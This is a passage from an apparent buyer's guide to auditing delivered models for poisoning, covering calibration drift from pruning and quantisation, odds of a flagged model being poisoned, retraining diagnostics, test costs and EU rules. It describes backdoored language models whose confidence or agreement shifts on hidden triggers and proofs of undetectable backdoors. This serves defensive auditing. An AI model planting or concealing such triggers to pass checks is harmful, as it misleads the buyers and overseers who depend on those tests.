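|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.1 | 0.384 |
| 1 | 82.0 | 0.088 |
| 4 | 82.2 | 0.342 |
| 8 | 82.3 | 0.336 |
| 12 | 80.0 | 0.333 |

Removing one layer hardly changed accuracy but shrank the fall in score by 77%. Removing three more layers restored most of the original fall. This is one of the most extreme results in the study and comes from only 200 questions. Still, a buyer who received the model with one layer missing would have good reason to suspect that its explanations had been manipulated.

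Calibration tended to get worse as Tropeano and colleagues removed more layers from the Mistral and Llama models. They suggest that pruning shifts the logits slightly, which can change the confidence without changing the top label. But the Qwen models' calibration improved on sentiment analysis.

*When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (2024) examined GPTQ, a common quantisation method. According to the summary of its findings in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), storing weights in 4 bits lowers confidence in correct answers and raises calibration error, mainly on inputs the original model was already unsure about. Harm concentrated in one region of the inputs can therefore look targeted when compression caused it. The buyer should ask whether the supplier compressed the model and, if so, compress his reference models in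 the same way.

A difference in training data can also lead an auditor to suspect tampering where there was none. Suppose a hospital trains its reference models on scans from its own machines, while the supplier trained on scans from other machines. The delivered model will probably do worse on the hospital's scans even if nobody tampered with it. To check whether the difference in scans explains the gap, the hospital can test all the models on scans from a third source.

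### How often a flagged model is poisoned

Suppose 1 model in 100 is poisoned, and a check flags 90% of poisoned models and 5% of unpoisoned ones. Among 10,000 models, 100 are poisoned, and the check flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 unpoisoned models. So 90 of the 585 flagged models, or about 15%, are poisoned.

The same calculation in terms of odds shows what the check contributes:

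$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times\frac{0.90}{0.05} = \frac{2}{11}.$$

The first fraction is the odds of poisoning before the test. A failed check multiplies those odds by 18, whatever they were, and a passed check multiplies them by 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11.

| Share of models poisoned | Chance of poisoning after a failed check (%) | Chance after a passed check (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8 | 0.01 |
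| 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10 | 67 | 1.2 |

The buyer rarely knows the true share, but he can judge whether his case is closer to the first row or the last. A model from an anonymous account on a public website deserves more suspicion than one from a long-standing supplier.

More than 5% of unpoisoned models may fail the check. A threshold based on reference models allows for differences between seeds, but not for compression or label errors that didn't affect the reference models. If such causes made 20% of unpoisoned models fail, only about 4% of flagged models would be poisoned in the case where 1 in 100 models is poisoned.

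A second failed check with the same error rates would raise the 15% to 77% if the two checks' errors were independent, but they often aren't. Pruning, for example, can damage calibration and explanations together, so a model may fail both checks without having been poisoned.

### Finding the cause

The buyer should first ask whether an unlucky random seed could explain the result. A statistical test that compares two models on the same inputs accounts for the choice of inputs but not the choice of seed. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds variation between seeds to such comparisons in medical imaging, and shows by simulation that this raises the evidence needed to claim one model is better than another.

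Suppose the robust accuracy of a delivered model is 5 points below that of a single reference model, with both near 50%. If each was tested on its own 1,000 images, the difference has a standard error of 2.2 points from sampling alone, so the drop looks significant. If robust accuracy also varies between training seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error rises to 3.6 points and the drop could easily be due to chance. Testing more reference models would help show whether it is.

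The next step is to check whether the harm is concentrated in one class or region. Concentration alone is weak evidence of poisoning, because seeds can affect groups differently. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to recognise skin conditions, changing only the seed of the final training stage, and found that accuracy on some skin types varied more between models than overall accuracy did. To see whether small samples explained this, they shuffled the skin types among the images and measured the variation again. Chance could account for the variation in three of the four skin types they checked. For the fourth, only 3% of shuffles produced as much variation. The chance that at least one of four groups would reach that level by luck is about 11%, and D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory.

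Harm concentrated in one group is more suspicious when ordinary training would not be expected to single out that group, as with the loan applicants in the Mirage experiments. It is harder to explain innocently if the reference models show no such harm to the same group.

Retraining gives stronger evidence. Each row of the table needs several seeds.

| Training run | If the defect remains | If the defect disappears |
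|---|---|---|
| Supplier's data and code, new seeds | The data or the recipe probably causes it | The seed was unlucky, or someone picked or edited the delivered model |
| Trusted data, supplier's code | The recipe probably causes it | The supplier's data probably cause it |
| Supplier's data without one source, supplier's code | The cause lies elsewhere, or in several sources | That source contributes to it |

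A trusted dataset is often smaller than the supplier's. When it is, the buyer should also train on a random subset of the supplier's data that is the same size as the trusted dataset. Otherwise, the buyer could mistake the effect of having less data for the effect of removing bad data.

With ten sources and five seeds, leaving out one source at a time takes 50 training runs, plus five with all the sources. This method can also fail if either of two poisoned sources is enough to cause the defect, because removing one leaves the other to cause it. This is a realistic worry. *UTrace* (2024), which presents a tool for tracing poisoning to the responsible data owner, tests the tool with ten owners, of whom one to four are malicious.

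The buyer can reverse the procedure by starting with trusted data and adding one source at a time. But a source may look harmless on its own because it contains too little poison, as in the weakest version of *Deferred Poisoning*. Leaving out a different half of the sources each time can expose poison spread over many of them.

Other methods trace a fault back to individual training examples. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) describes several that start from a misclassified input. One repeatedly groups the training examples and discards the harmless groups, while another estimates how much each example influenced the mistake. These methods don't directly apply when the label is right and only the confidence or explanation is wrong. They may also need records that nobody kept. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) notes that tracing methods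 for federated learning typically rely on gradients stored during training, which developers of code-completion models don't keep.

Even if the buyer finds the examples that caused the failure, a bug may have produced them. A deliberate attack would be more likely if every error came from one account and gave the same class the same wrong label.

The buyer can compare seeds and groups without the supplier's help, using his own reference models. He needs the supplier's training recipe to retrain on trusted data. The other retraining runs require the supplier's data and a record of each example's source. A supplier who won't release the data could let a neutral third party do the training. If the supplier also refuses this, the buyer can't tell whether a problem came from bad data or from an edit to the model.

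### When to reject without knowing the cause

If a model fails a requirement that the buyer and supplier agreed on, the buyer can reject it without knowing the cause. Suppose a lender's contract allows a signed calibration gap of at most 3 points in any listed group, and the delivered model has a gap of 20 points for applicants under 25. Many of these applicants will go to the wrong queue whether an attack, a bug or compression caused the gap. The lender can reject the model because of that harm, without accusing anyone.

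Lukas and Kerschbaum treat arousing suspicion as a real drawback for attackers, because an attack strong enough to do so may lead the model's owner to discard or retrain the model even without identifying the trigger.

The decision is harder if the model meets every agreed requirement but looks unusual compared with the reference models. Some unpoisoned models will look unusual too, so the buyer should ask for an explanation before deciding.

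If the buyer plans to accept a replacement, he also needs to know what caused the defect. A supplier who retrains on the same contaminated data will probably reproduce it, perhaps in a milder form that passes the check. Knowing the cause also helps the buyer decide whether to retest any other models he has that were trained on that data.

### Repair and diagnosis

A successful repair doesn't reveal the cause of a defect. Suppose three models are each overconfident by 10 points. The supplier quantised one, trained another for too long, and deliberately set the wrong temperature for the third. Fitting a new temperature on trusted data might correct all three. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* cites work that recalibrated quantised models successfully, and takes this as a sign that quantisation distorts confidence systematically. But a dishonest supplier can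 also distort confidence systematically. Successful recalibration shows only that a simple adjustment, applied to all predictions, removes most of the error.

Recalibration can also conceal a targeted defect. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time in every group. Its confidence is 90% for most people, but only 30% for a targeted group that makes up 5% of the test. The overall signed gap, average confidence minus accuracy, is then 0.05 × (−60), or −3 points. Adding 3 points to every confidence closes the overall gap, but leaves most people with a gap of +3 points and the targeted group with one of −57. The buyer should compute the group results before and after any recalibration, and keep an untouched copy of the delivered model, because a repair may destroy evidence of the defect.

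Detecting a trigger is also a separate task from removing one. Lukas and Kerschbaum repair a suspected model by training it to represent images internally as differently as possible from a frozen copy of itself, while keeping its accuracy on trusted images. This removed the six data-poisoning attacks they tried and lowered accuracy by at most 2%. On ImageNet, it needed trusted data amounting to 2.5% of the training set. An owner can repair a model this way without knowing whether it had a trigger. On large models, by contrast, their detector and an older one often detected that a model was poisoned but could not reconstruct the trigger well enough to repair it.

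The repair is meant to correct wrong labels, and the extra training could change calibration or explanations. The buyer should therefore treat the repaired model as new and repeat every check.

### What a passed check leaves out

A passed check covers only the properties and inputs that the buyer tested. This matters most for models with triggers, such as those that give a false explanation or make a system withhold answers only when a small square appears in the image.

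Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, built language models whose confidence is distorted only when a trigger is present. They fine-tuned four models on 2,000 six-option multiple-choice questions, half of which contained the trigger. For questions with the trigger, the training made the options' scores more equal while keeping the same option highest. The trigger could be a short inserted phrase, a small wording change such as "The answer is" instead of "Answer:", or instructions rewritten in the style of Shakespeare.

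Zeng and colleagues measured uncertainty in two ways. Entropy is higher when the scores are spread more evenly across the options. Conformal prediction gives a set of options meant to include the right one with a chosen probability, so a larger set means more uncertainty. They counted an attack as successful on a question if uncertainty rose at all, and reported the lower of the two measures' success rates. With the trigger phrase inserted, the rate on a fifth dataset was 100% for Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and 97.2% for Yi-34B, although the abstract gives 100% for all four. Accuracy on questions without the trigger stayed close to its original level.

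These rates don't measure how far confidence fell. If confidence drops from 90% to 89% and the other five options share the rest equally, entropy rises from 0.49 to 0.52, which counts as a success on that measure. A buyer would care much more about a fall to 20%.

The attack also worked with prompts and subjects not included in the training, though less reliably for one model. When Zeng and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, the rate fell to 76.8% for Mistral and stayed at 100% for the others. On medical questions with four options, Mistral's rate was 57.2%. If that figure is based on entropy, it is weak evidence, because adding an irrelevant phrase to an untampered model's questions might raise entropy about half the time.

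They tried three defences on Mistral, where the attack had worked every time:

| Defence | Success rate afterwards (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 2,000 clean questions | 100 |
| Deleting unusual words from the prompt (ONION) | 98 |
| Removing the 20% of weights closest to zero | 76.8 |

*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) lists the last two as the known defences against this attack, but neither would reassure a buyer much.

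The experiments cover only multiple-choice questions and underconfidence, and the attacker controls the fine-tuning as well as some of its data. An outsider who can only add examples to a dataset would have less control over the scores. Even so, a model poisoned this way would probably pass the calibration tests described earlier, including the tests by group, because an ordinary test set doesn't contain the trigger.

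Later work has attacked confidence at run time instead. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) altered prompts to change the confidence that GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B state in words. Language models normally state higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones, and the attacks can disrupt this pattern. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, raising the confidence required to act on an answer led to more rejected predictions but didn't reliably remove the errors caused by poisoned web pages.

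Guessing a trigger is rarely practical. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a model that agrees with a user's wrong suggestion whenever the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". Nothing in the model's ordinary behaviour reveals this phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases and 125 trillion three-word ones. A trigger can also be a style of writing. Testers have good reason to ask for the weights because, as the paper's title suggests, they may be able to find the trigger there.

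Standard benchmarks don't help detect poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a model fine-tuned on data that included poisoned examples scored about as well on such benchmarks as one fine-tuned on clean data.

### Hidden weaknesses that no practical test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that better tests will not always find a hidden weakness. In its hypothetical example, a bank pays a dishonest company to train a loan classifier. The classifier passes the bank's tests, and the company then sells applicants advice on which digits of the requested amount to change so that the bank approves the loan.

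Suppose a training method produces perfectly robust classifiers. A supplier who controls the training can instead produce a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, a slightly altered version that receives a different label. No one without the supplier's secret key can tell the two classifiers apart in any practical amount of computing time. How general this result is depends on the tester's access.

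| | Tester can only query the model | Tester also has the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain problems in mathematics are hard to solve |

A one-way function is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Most cryptography depends on such functions, so a buyer who trusts encryption already accepts the first assumption. The assumption for one of the network types in the second column concerns problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers also relies on such problems. Nobody has proved either assumption.

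The theorem means that passing PGD, AutoAttack or any other practical attack can't prove that an untrusted supplier's model is robust. The supplier may know of weaknesses that these attacks can't find, and a buyer who only queries the model can't rule them out by using more computing time or inventing a better attack.

Testing is still useful despite the theorem, which shows that a supplier can build an undetectable weakness, not that most hidden weaknesses are undetectable. Ordinary tests reveal signs of published attacks such as *Deferred Poisoning*. The theorem also applies to an attacker who controls the training. Goldwasser and colleagues think that a weakness planted by data poisoning alone, as when an outsider contaminates a public dataset, would probably be detectable.

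Access to the weights is also useful. Goldwasser and colleagues' method for classifiers in general is not designed to hide the added mechanism from someone who inspects the model. Their proof of complete concealment covers only the simple networks in the table, and they leave open whether it extends to other popular training methods.

The theorem is also consistent with certified radii from randomized smoothing, which hold for any base classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues propose averaging over noisy inputs as a defence that doesn't require finding the weakness. But the noise must be large compared with the supplier's secret changes. A supplier who knows the noise level can prepare larger changes, or build a model that needs so much noise to be safe that it becomes useless on ordinary inputs. Keeping the noise level secret is difficult because an honest supplier needs it to train the base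 classifier properly.

Fine-tuning the delivered model may not remove the weakness either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that someone can rebuild any network so that it gives the same outputs but doesn't change under further training by gradient descent. A buyer could notice that the weights never change but would still have to discard the model.

The buyer can also verify the training by having the supplier prove cryptographically that he ran the agreed program on the agreed data. The buyer must supply the random numbers, or generate them jointly with the supplier, because a supplier who controls only those numbers can still plant the weakness in the simple networks. The proof takes considerably more computing than the training does. This approach works only when the supplier provides nothing but computing power, since a buyer who relies on him to design the training has no agreed program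 to verify.

### Suppliers who prepare for the tests

Even without cryptography, a supplier who knows exactly how the buyer will test a model can make it do well on those tests and badly elsewhere. The buyer can't prevent this entirely, but three measures make it harder.

The most useful precaution is the one already recommended, using test data that the supplier has never seen. The buyer can also withhold the random seeds and some of the settings, such as the exact sizes of the input changes or the explanation method. The buyer can keep these details secret and still fix the plan before testing by sending the supplier a cryptographic fingerprint of the plan (a short code computed from the file) before delivery and the plan itself after the test. If the plan includes some random text, the supplier can't work it out from the fingerprint. The buyer can't secretly change the plan after seeing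 the results, because the fingerprint would no longer match. To build a suitable model, the supplier still needs to know from the start which properties the buyer will test and what results are acceptable.

A fingerprint can also show whether the deployed model is the one the buyer tested. He computes it from the copy he tests and again from the copy he puts into service, then compares the two. It should cover the weights, the code that prepares the inputs, the temperature and any smoothing settings, since a change to any of these could alter the results. Rounding the weights to 4 bits changes the fingerprint, and the earlier calibration and explanation results may no longer hold. A buyer who intends to compress the model should do so before testing it.

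A fingerprint is less useful for a hosted model because the supplier could report the tested model's fingerprint while running a different model. The buyer still needs the repeat tests or cryptographic proofs described earlier.

The remaining measure is a record of where the training data came from. It should list each example's source, collection date and labeller. Nobody can retrain the model with one source left out at a time unless they have this record. The supplier has to keep it from the start, because it may be impossible to reconstruct after a failed test.

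A dishonest supplier can falsify records, so the buyer should check a random sample with the original sources. If a share $q$ of the records is false, a sample of $n$ will include at least one false record with probability

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If 5% of the records are false, checking 59 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.5% are false, the same chance requires checking 598. Such a check would almost certainly miss a few hundred poisoned examples among millions.

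## What the checks cost and what buyers are required to test

Measuring accuracy on 10,000 inputs takes 10,000 model evaluations, while certifying 500 inputs takes 50 million. Few buyers can run every check on every model, so it helps to know how much computation each one takes, which ones an application needs and which ones the law requires.

### Cost of each check

The table shows the number of evaluations needed to test one model. Computing a gradient takes about as long as three ordinary evaluations, so each gradient counts as three.

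| Check | Inputs | Evaluations per input | Total | Model must return | Correct labels needed | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | Labels | Yes | Low |
| Calibration | 10,000 | 0 extra | 0 | Scores | Yes | Low |
| Random noise, four strengths | 10,000 | 4 | 40,000 | Labels | Yes | Low |
| PGD | 10,000 | 180 | 1.8 million | Gradients | Yes | High |
| AutoAttack | 1,000 | Up to 11,000 | 11 million | Scores and gradients | Yes | Medium |
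| Certified radii | 500 | 100,100 | 50 million | Labels | Yes | Medium |
| Gradient heatmaps, with stability | 500 | 303 | 150,000 | Gradients | No | Medium |
| LIME | 500 | 5,000 | 2.5 million | Scores | No | Medium |
| Kernel SHAP | 500 | 208,800 | 104 million | Scores | No | Medium |

Measuring calibration needs no extra model runs if the buyer saved the scores from the accuracy test. The PGD row uses Durgule's settings of 20 steps and three random starts. PGD testing needs the most skill because someone has to judge whether the attack failed or the model is robust. The standard version of AutoAttack's code takes up to 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 random-search queries for an image on which every attack fails. It takes fewer if an earlier attack succeeds.

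LIME's software makes 5,000 altered copies of each input by default. Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that needs only the model's scores, tries 2,048 combinations of features plus two for each feature. For each combination, it fills in the left-out features with values from every row of the background data. With 20 features and 100 background rows, one explanation takes 2,088 × 100 = 208,800 model evaluations.

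The heatmap row includes a hundred random changes to each image. The same stability test with LIME on 500 inputs would take about 250 million evaluations, so a buyer might test only 50.

### One case in hours and dollars

Suppose a supplier delivers a ResNet-50 trained for 90 passes over 1.28 million photographs, about the size of ImageNet. The buyer trains ten reference models the same way and runs every check in the table except LIME and Kernel SHAP on all eleven models. Assume that a rented graphics card evaluates 2,000 photographs a second and costs $2 an hour, that labelling a photograph costs $0.30, and that a tester costs $800 a day.

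| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running the checks on eleven models | 96 hours of computing | $193 |
| Training ten reference models | 480 hours of computing | $960 |
| Labelling the test photographs | 10,000 | $3,000 |
| Staff | 15 days | $12,000 |
| *Total* | | *$16,153* |

Certification takes 7 of the 8.8 hours of testing per model, but all computing accounts for only 7% of the total cost. Running fewer evaluations would therefore save little money, at least when the buyer has a copy of the model.

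The total assumes the buyer already has trusted training data. Labelling 1.28 million photographs would cost another $384,000, far more than everything else combined. If the buyer instead trained a public model further on 50,000 trusted photographs, labelling them would cost only $15,000.

If the supplier used adversarial training with ten attack steps per photograph, each reference model takes about 11 times as much computing as it would with standard training, and all ten models together cost $10,560.

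Class-by-class certification is also expensive. With 500 photographs from each of ten classes, it takes about 765 hours for the eleven models and costs $1,529. Using 10,000 noisy copies per photograph instead of 100,000 cuts the time and cost to about a tenth. This hardly changes the certified radius of a photograph when 99% of its copies get the same label, so it is sensible to start with 10,000. The buyer can then use 100,000 for any class whose result is close to its threshold.

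A hosted model changes these proportions. Suppose the supplier charges $1 per 1,000 queries and allows 50 queries a second.

| Check on a hosted model | Queries | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 10,000 | $10 | 3 minutes |
| LIME on 500 inputs | 2.5 million | $2,500 | 14 hours |
| Certified radii of 500 inputs | 50 million | $50,000 | 12 days |
| Kernel SHAP on 500 inputs | 104 million | $104,000 | 24 days |

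A buyer who expects to need the last two should negotiate for a copy of the model or a bulk price before signing.

### An order of testing for three buyers

The checks that take the fewest resources should come first, because a model that fails one may not need the more demanding ones. The order also depends on how the buyer will use the model. A company that never looks at confidence scores gains little from testing calibration.

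| Step | Low-stakes classifier, labels only | Credit or medical model that may decline to decide | Safety-critical vision system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accuracy by class | Accuracy and declined cases by group | Accuracy by class |
| 2 | Random noise | Calibration by group | Random noise |
| 3 | Attack images made on another model | Changes to sensitive features | PGD by class |
| 4 | Repeat after delivery | Explanations, compared with reference models | AutoAttack at several sizes |
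| 5 | – | Noise and other small changes | Calibration, then certified radii if smoothing is in use |

A shop that uses a hosted service to sort product photographs into categories might label 2,000 of its own photographs, send each one once unaltered and twice with noise, and add 1,000 attack images made using a public model. The 7,000 queries would cost $7, the labels $600 and a day's work $800. The shop probably can't justify reference models, so it should set fixed requirements, such as 90% accuracy in every category, and reject a service that misses them for any reason.

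The shop could also run a trial-and-error attack that needs only the model's labels. At 10,000 queries per photograph, attacking 200 photographs would cost $2,000 and take 11 hours, which is hard to justify for a product catalogue. If it skips this attack, the shop may miss weaknesses particular to this model, since images made on another model may not reveal them. The shop also can't see the confidence scores, but if the service sometimes declines to answer, the shop can count how often this happens in each category.

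For a lender, whether the model abstains matters as much as the labels it predicts. The first test should record how often the model abstains in each group and how often its top label would have been right in those cases. If a model abstains on 30% of young applicants but would have been right in 92% of those cases, that needs an explanation. Calibration by group should come next because it needs no further evaluations.

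Small models for tabular data often train in minutes, so the lender can train 19 reference models and reject a delivered model that does worse than all of them. Even Kernel SHAP is manageable. At 100,000 rows a second, explaining 500 applicants takes about 17 minutes per model. Before running it, the lender should test the model directly by changing only an applicant's race or sex, which takes one extra evaluation.

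Getting correct labels is harder. At 85% accuracy, measuring a group's signed calibration gap with a standard error of 1.5 points takes roughly 570 people whose outcomes the lender knows, or 5,700 for ten groups. A lender learns whether someone repays only after granting a loan. If it has always turned away self-employed applicants, it has no outcomes to show whether the model's low confidence for them is justified. Hospitals have a similar problem when they biopsy only patients who already look ill. Calibration therefore remains unchecked in any group without known outcomes, which may be the group someone wanted to exclude. A lender could get some of these outcomes by approving a small random sample of borderline applicants from such groups, though some of them would not repay.

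For a safety-critical vision system, such as one that reads road signs, buyers should spend most of the testing budget on robustness. They should run PGD by class before AutoAttack because it takes little enough computation to use on a large sample. Calibration matters if the system hands control to a person when its confidence is low, and in that case the buyer should also measure how often it does so. Heatmaps can help engineers find the cause of a failure, but buyers should not accept a model just because its heatmaps look good.

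This buyer's attack tests change each pixel by at most 8/255, so they don't cover changes outside that limit, such as a sticker on a sign, an unusual camera angle or low winter sun. Road trials and tests with altered scenes have to cover those.

None of the three plans reliably finds a hidden trigger.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed legal requirements considered here. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include credit assessment systems and systems built into medical devices, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission's text of Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and, "where appropriate", measures against data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples. The supplier must declare the accuracy level and accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. The article doesn't mention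 calibration or explanations, and it sets no test or pass mark. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

Article 13 requires the instructions to state the level of robustness for which the supplier tested the system. Article 86 gives people affected by some high-risk decisions a right to a meaningful explanation from the organisation that used the system. Neither article prescribes a way to check the robustness figure or the explanation.

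The duty in Article 15 falls on the "provider", normally the supplier, so a company that buys a finished system doesn't have to run any of the checks itself. But the Act also counts an organisation as a provider if it has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. A bank that commissions a credit model could therefore owe the duty itself.

The cybersecurity duty also concerns attacks by "unauthorised third parties". A lender that lowers its own model's confidence in certain applicants is not a third party, so this duty doesn't obviously apply to it, although discrimination law might.

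The requirements don't apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used for credit, and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to *AI Act* (2025, since updated) by the European Parliament's research service. Legislators postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

### Draft standards

These standards matter because the Act's wording is so general. Under the Act, a system that meets a harmonised standard (one that the EU has cited in its Official Journal) is presumed to comply with the requirements that the standard covers. The European Parliament's research service reports that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the requested standards, on quality management.

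A standard on robustness seems some way off. In *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), the Serbian standards institute, ISS, lists a draft that covered accuracy and robustness together and was open for comment until January 2026. The committee has since split the two topics. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* now has a separate Part 4 on accuracy, and the German institute DIN's listing of the framework gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the project for Part 5, on robustness. A non-binding robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, still refers to the combined draft.

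The cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is further along. It went out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027. Its definition of data poisoning covers any manipulation of training data that affects a system's behaviour, which is broad enough to include damage to calibration or explanations. It has clauses on poisoning resistance, adversarial testing, what a tester should assume the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. But no clause specifically covers calibration or explanations, and the one on testing for poisoning is less than a page long, so it is unlikely to specify tests as precisely as a buyer would want. Providers who can't reasonably use a technique may substitute another if they justify the substitution in the documentation.

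The first edition may also keep faults that reviewers point out. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional fast track in which a draft that gets a positive response at the comment stage can skip the formal vote. The committee then deals with any comments in the next version.

Researchers have criticised both the law and the standards for lacking detail. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, tried to bring the Act's legal terms closer to those of machine-learning research, and found shortcomings in its provisions on robustness and cybersecurity. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that a system's robustness depends on which aspect of performance should stay stable, which changes the system must withstand, and where it operates. The paper proposes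 several layers of standards, because one general standard can't settle these questions for both a loan model and a road-sign reader.

### Guidance outside the AI Act

Buyers can already use methods from international standards. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), published by Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks and the ISO/IEC TS 6254 specification on explainability as published. ISO/IEC 4213, on measuring classifier performance, and the 42119 series, on testing AI, were still under development in July 2026. No title in the list mentions calibration.

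Part 2 of the 24029 series, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, covers the use of formal methods "to prove robustness properties". Certified radii serve the same purpose. A draft Part 3 from ISO/IEC covers statistical methods, which explore many possible inputs and can supplement other robustness tests. Both are guides to measurement, so a contract that cites them still needs its own limits.

The NIST taxonomy gives buyers and suppliers a common vocabulary for attacks and defences. It sorts attacks by aims such as breaking a system's availability or integrity, but has no separate category for damaged calibration or misleading explanations.

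In April 2025 the White House budget office issued two memoranda to US federal agencies, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. They require agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use and monitor it afterwards, but prescribe no measure of robust accuracy, calibration or explanation quality. An agency without access to the model itself may query it, or send test data to the vendor and receive the results. The second option protects poorly against a dishonest vendor, who could alter the results and would also see the test inputs.

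Public buyers in Europe can use model contract clauses that a procurement network supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. The clauses for high-risk systems largely follow Article 15 and leave the accuracy levels and robustness measures to annexes that the parties fill in. The clauses also require the supplier to help explain individual decisions.

| Document | Secondary properties covered | What it sets |
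|---|---|---|
| Article 15 of the AI Act | Robustness | A duty, and a declaration of accuracy |
| prEN 18282 (draft) | Robustness to attack | Testing and acceptance criteria |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Robustness | Methods |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Explanations | Objectives and approaches |
| NIST taxonomy | Robustness to attack | Vocabulary |
| US memoranda | None specifically | A duty to test |
| European model clauses | Robustness and explanations | Duties, with levels left to the parties |

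None of these documents has a specific requirement for calibration, even though it is the secondary property that takes the fewest resources to test and it determines which cases a cautious system passes to a person. A buyer can close this gap by listing calibration in the contract among the accuracy metrics the supplier must declare.

### Contract terms

A contract clause such as "The model shall be robust" gives the buyer very little to enforce. A usable clause answers the questions raised in *Lost in Vagueness*. For example, it could require robust accuracy of at least 45% in every class, under the standard version of AutoAttack, with pixel changes up to 2/255, on photographs from the cameras the buyer will use. A clause for a lender might allow a signed calibration gap of at most 3 points in each listed group and state the minimum group size.

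The contract should also say what happens after a failure. Useful terms are a right to reject the model without proving the cause, a duty to keep records of where the training data came from, and access for a neutral third party who can retrain the model. The buyer should also ask for notice of every update to a hosted model and the right to repeat the tests each time.

There is little public evidence of what acceptance tests buyers run today, so it is unclear how many ask for these checks. Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Those interviews are old and covered developers as well as buyers, and the researchers didn't ask specifically about calibration or explanations.

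### The case for spending less

There seems to be no documented case of anyone poisoning a model's robustness, calibration or explanations outside research. He, Mehra, Rabanser and their colleagues all attacked models they had trained themselves. Known poisoning attacks by real attackers have had other aims. In 2018 Google reported at least four large attempts by spammers to mislead Gmail's spam filter into accepting their messages. Such attacks damage accuracy, which ordinary monitoring can detect.

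The lack of reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because a buyer who measures only accuracy would not notice these attacks. If 100 had happened and each had a 1% chance of being reported, there would still be a 37% chance of no reports. A low rate is plausible, though, because a criminal usually gains more from making a model give the wrong answer than from making it fragile or less confident.

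The published attacks are also hard to carry out. Poisoning a fifth of the training images was not enough for two of the main robustness attacks, and an outsider rarely controls even that much. Mehra and colleagues suggest that an attacker could put poisoned data online and wait for someone to collect it, or contribute it to a crowdsourced dataset. They conclude that careful selection of training data matters even for models with certified robustness.

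Controlling where data comes from is a relatively cheap defence against such outsiders. A supplier can limit each contributor or website to, say, 2% of any class, which makes it hard for a single attacker to poison most of a class without using many accounts. These controls also protect every model later trained on the data, whereas the tests must be repeated for each model. If checking a record against its original source takes 20 minutes, the 59-record sample suggested earlier takes about 20 hours and costs about $2,000 at the rate assumed above.

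Clean data does not protect a buyer from a supplier who manipulates the training itself or picks a convenient random seed. A cryptographic proof that the supplier followed the agreed training could rule out some of this, but Rabanser and colleagues note that existing methods are feasible only for simple models. A buyer should therefore spend first on data records if he trusts the supplier but not the supplier's sources, and first on testing if he doubts the supplier.

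Some simple arithmetic shows when testing is worthwhile. If the tests cost $C$, catch a share $d$ of defective models, and a defect in use would cost $H$, they pay for themselves when the share of defective models is above

$$p = \frac{C}{dH}.$$

If checking a model for poisoning costs $16,000 and catches 80% of cases, and each missed case causes $500,000 of harm, the check breaks even when 4% of models are poisoned. If only 1 model in 10,000 is poisoned, the check saves an average of $40 per model, so it isn't worth the $16,000.

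But the same tests also find accidental defects, which are probably far more common than poisoning. If 1 delivered model in 20 has a serious defect, the average saving is $20,000 per model. Nobody knows the true rate, but extra training passes and pruning were enough to cause such defects in studies by Khan and Misri and by Tropeano and colleagues.

This reply best supports calibration by group and tests with noise, blur or a new camera, which resemble conditions a model will meet in ordinary use. PGD and AutoAttack search a vast number of possible changes for the most harmful one, which ordinary inputs rarely contain. Certified radii also describe the worst case. A buyer who fears only accidents can therefore skip these three and spend the money on labels for small groups. Spam filters, fraud detectors and other systems whose users gain by fooling them need testing with PGD and AutoAttack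 whether or not anyone poisoned the training data.
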